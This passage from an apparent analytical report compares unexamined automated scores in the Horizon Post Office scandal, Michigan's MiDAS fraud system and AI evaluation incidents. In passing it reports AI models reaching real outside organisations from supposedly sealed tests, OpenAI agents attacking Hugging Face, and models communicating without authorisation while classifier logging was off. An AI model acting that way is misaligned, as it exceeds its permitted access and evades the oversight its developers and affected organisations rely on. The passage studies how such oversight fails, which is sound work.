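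A change in the law made it harder for defendants to challenge the software. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on computer records in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but to challenge the computer records, the defendant first had to produce some evidence of a fault.

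This presumption is convenient and often harmless. Trials involve huge numbers of phone records, bank statements and breath tests, and few trials would finish if experts had to vouch for each item. It also works fairly well for a device that someone regularly tests against a known standard. But subpostmasters could not see Fujitsu's error log, so they could seldom produce the evidence the law required of them.

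The Post Office sued Lee Castleton in 2006 over a shortfall of about £26,000. He had called the helpline dozens of times. He could not afford a lawyer, and the judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts were wrong. He lost, had to pay more than £300,000 in legal costs, and went bankrupt.

The Post Office's usual defence was that Horizon was robust and handled vast numbers of transactions correctly. Even if true, this was little help in judging a particular shortfall. In a hypothetical case, 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 over 15 years. A court needs to know what share of *unexplained shortfalls* the software caused, and a low overall error rate does not establish that.

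A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, forced the Post Office to disclose the technical records. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that the original version had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

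The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people were convicted, including those prosecuted by other authorities, and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate. By then the government had paid out more than £1 billion. Earlier that year, it had also asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption.

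### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for fraudulent unemployment claims. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated some ordinary differences as signs of fraud.

One cause was that MiDAS averaged earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January, lost the job, and correctly reported no income when claiming benefits in February and March. MiDAS would spread the $6,000 over 13 weeks, or about $460 a week, so the claimant would seem to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim.

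MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software could issue a fraud finding against them. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the normal deadline for an appeal had passed.

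The agency could have noticed the problem from complaints and from its own figures, since MiDAS produced far more fraud findings than the agency had made before. But an agency that buys software to catch more fraud can easily take a jump in findings as a sign that the software works. Claimants who wanted to object often could not get through by phone. Their lawyers took the matter to federal officials and, in April 2015, to a federal court. The agency stopped letting the software decide alone in August 2015, after 22 months.

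The agency then reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 of the fully automated findings. Both 93% and 85% are shares of the people the software accused, so they do not show what share of honest claimants it accused. A wrong fraud finding also does not always mean that the agency had paid the right amount, because a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

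Findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often, but human involvement may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have handled types of case in which fraud was more common. Even if human involvement explains the whole difference, staff still approved a wrong accusation in 44% of the findings they took part in. We would expect this result from reviewers who see the software's conclusion first and lack the time and evidence to test it.

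Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Some of the people it had accused had already lost their savings or filed for bankruptcy.

### What the cases have in common

The cases lasted for very different periods, and outsiders ended three of them:

| Case | Time before it ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | 3 months for the incidents first found, about 7 for the January one | A competitor's disclosure |
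| Unlogged classifiers | 11 months | Anthropic's own discovery |
| Horizon | About 20 years to the High Court ruling | A lawsuit by subpostmasters |
| MiDAS | 22 months | Complaints and a federal lawsuit |

In each case the organisation had records that it did not read. Anthropic had the transcripts, Fujitsu had its error log, and the Michigan agency had wage records showing when people had worked. A setting prevented the classifiers' flags from being stored, but the conversations survived. Keeping records made it possible to work out later what had happened, but it did not shorten any of the delays. Catching such problems sooner requires somebody to read the records on a schedule or write a rule that searches them.

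Nobody was clearly responsible for investigating the anomalies. Anthropic and Irregular each assumed that the test environment was sealed. Fujitsu knew about faults in Horizon, while the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. OpenAI had a similar problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Casar's letter, which cites the company's own report, an OpenAI team had observed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it.

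Even a warning that has an owner can go uninvestigated if that person can dismiss it too easily. Anthropic reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags on its training exercises as false positives, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal, and having a colleague check a few dismissals, would also show how often reviewers are wrong.

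People misread silence in both cases. At Anthropic, they took an absence of alerts as a sign that the models were behaving, and in Michigan, they counted an absence of replies against the claimant. Both inferences depend on a working channel, so neither holds if the logging is off or the claimant never read the questionnaire. An organisation can test the channel by sending a known case through it, such as a harmless message that should trigger the classifier, or a letter to claimants whose answers it already has.

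The harm was greatest where people who doubted a score also had to disprove it. Subpostmasters had to find faults in software they could not inspect, and claimants had to answer accusations they had not seen. It would be fairer, and usually faster, for whoever holds the records to check the score. A Fujitsu engineer could search the error log in much less time than a subpostmaster would need to find an expert and obtain a court order.

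If an organisation must investigate every doubt, people can block any unwelcome decision by objecting to it. Evaluators can prevent this by asking objectors to identify a specific fault before they change a score, but that is fair only if objectors can see the relevant records. If they can't, a specific discrepancy, such as a shortfall that appears twice for one transaction, should be enough to start an investigation.

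Outsiders who doubt an AI developer's safety claims are in a similar position. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July incidents, and he replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and given METR wider access, both of which make it easier for others to identify a specific fault.

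### Why the cases do not show how often harm occurs

People hear about unexamined scores mainly when something goes wrong. If a company doesn't investigate a surprising score that turns out to be sound, there is no lawsuit, inquiry or disclosure, and often no record that the score went unexamined.

Suppose organisations accept 10,000 surprising scores without review, and half of the resulting failures become public. The public will hear of 50 failures if 1% of the decisions cause serious harm, and 500 if 10% do. Either way, people can study only failures, and without knowing that there were 10,000 decisions, they cannot tell whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

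The same problem affects the mechanisms the cases have in common. Records went unread in all four cases, but most organisations that never have a serious failure may leave records unread too. If 90% of organisations do, four picked at random would all do so 66% of the time. The argument for reading records therefore rests on what the unread records contained, which in each case was the evidence that later exposed the fault. To measure how much reading records reduces harm, a researcher would have to compare organisations that read them with similar ones that don't.

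Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were. A model's statement that its target is real is easy to spot when an investigator already knows which of 141,006 transcripts to open. Two other examples are stronger because someone could have written down in advance that a sealed machine should make zero connections and that people who test for dangerous answers should trigger alerts.

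The public record can omit failures as well as harmless decisions. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them. If OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident, Anthropic might not have looked, and the record would then contain one case fewer. The faults that most often stay hidden are probably those that harm people gradually or affect people who cannot afford a lawyer.

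Only a complete review gives a rate, and that rate applies only to the system and period reviewed. Michigan found that 70% of its fraud findings were wrong. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates count different things, so neither is a useful general estimate. An organisation that wants its own rate has to record the surprising scores it accepts without review and later investigate a random sample of them, including those that seem to have done no harm.
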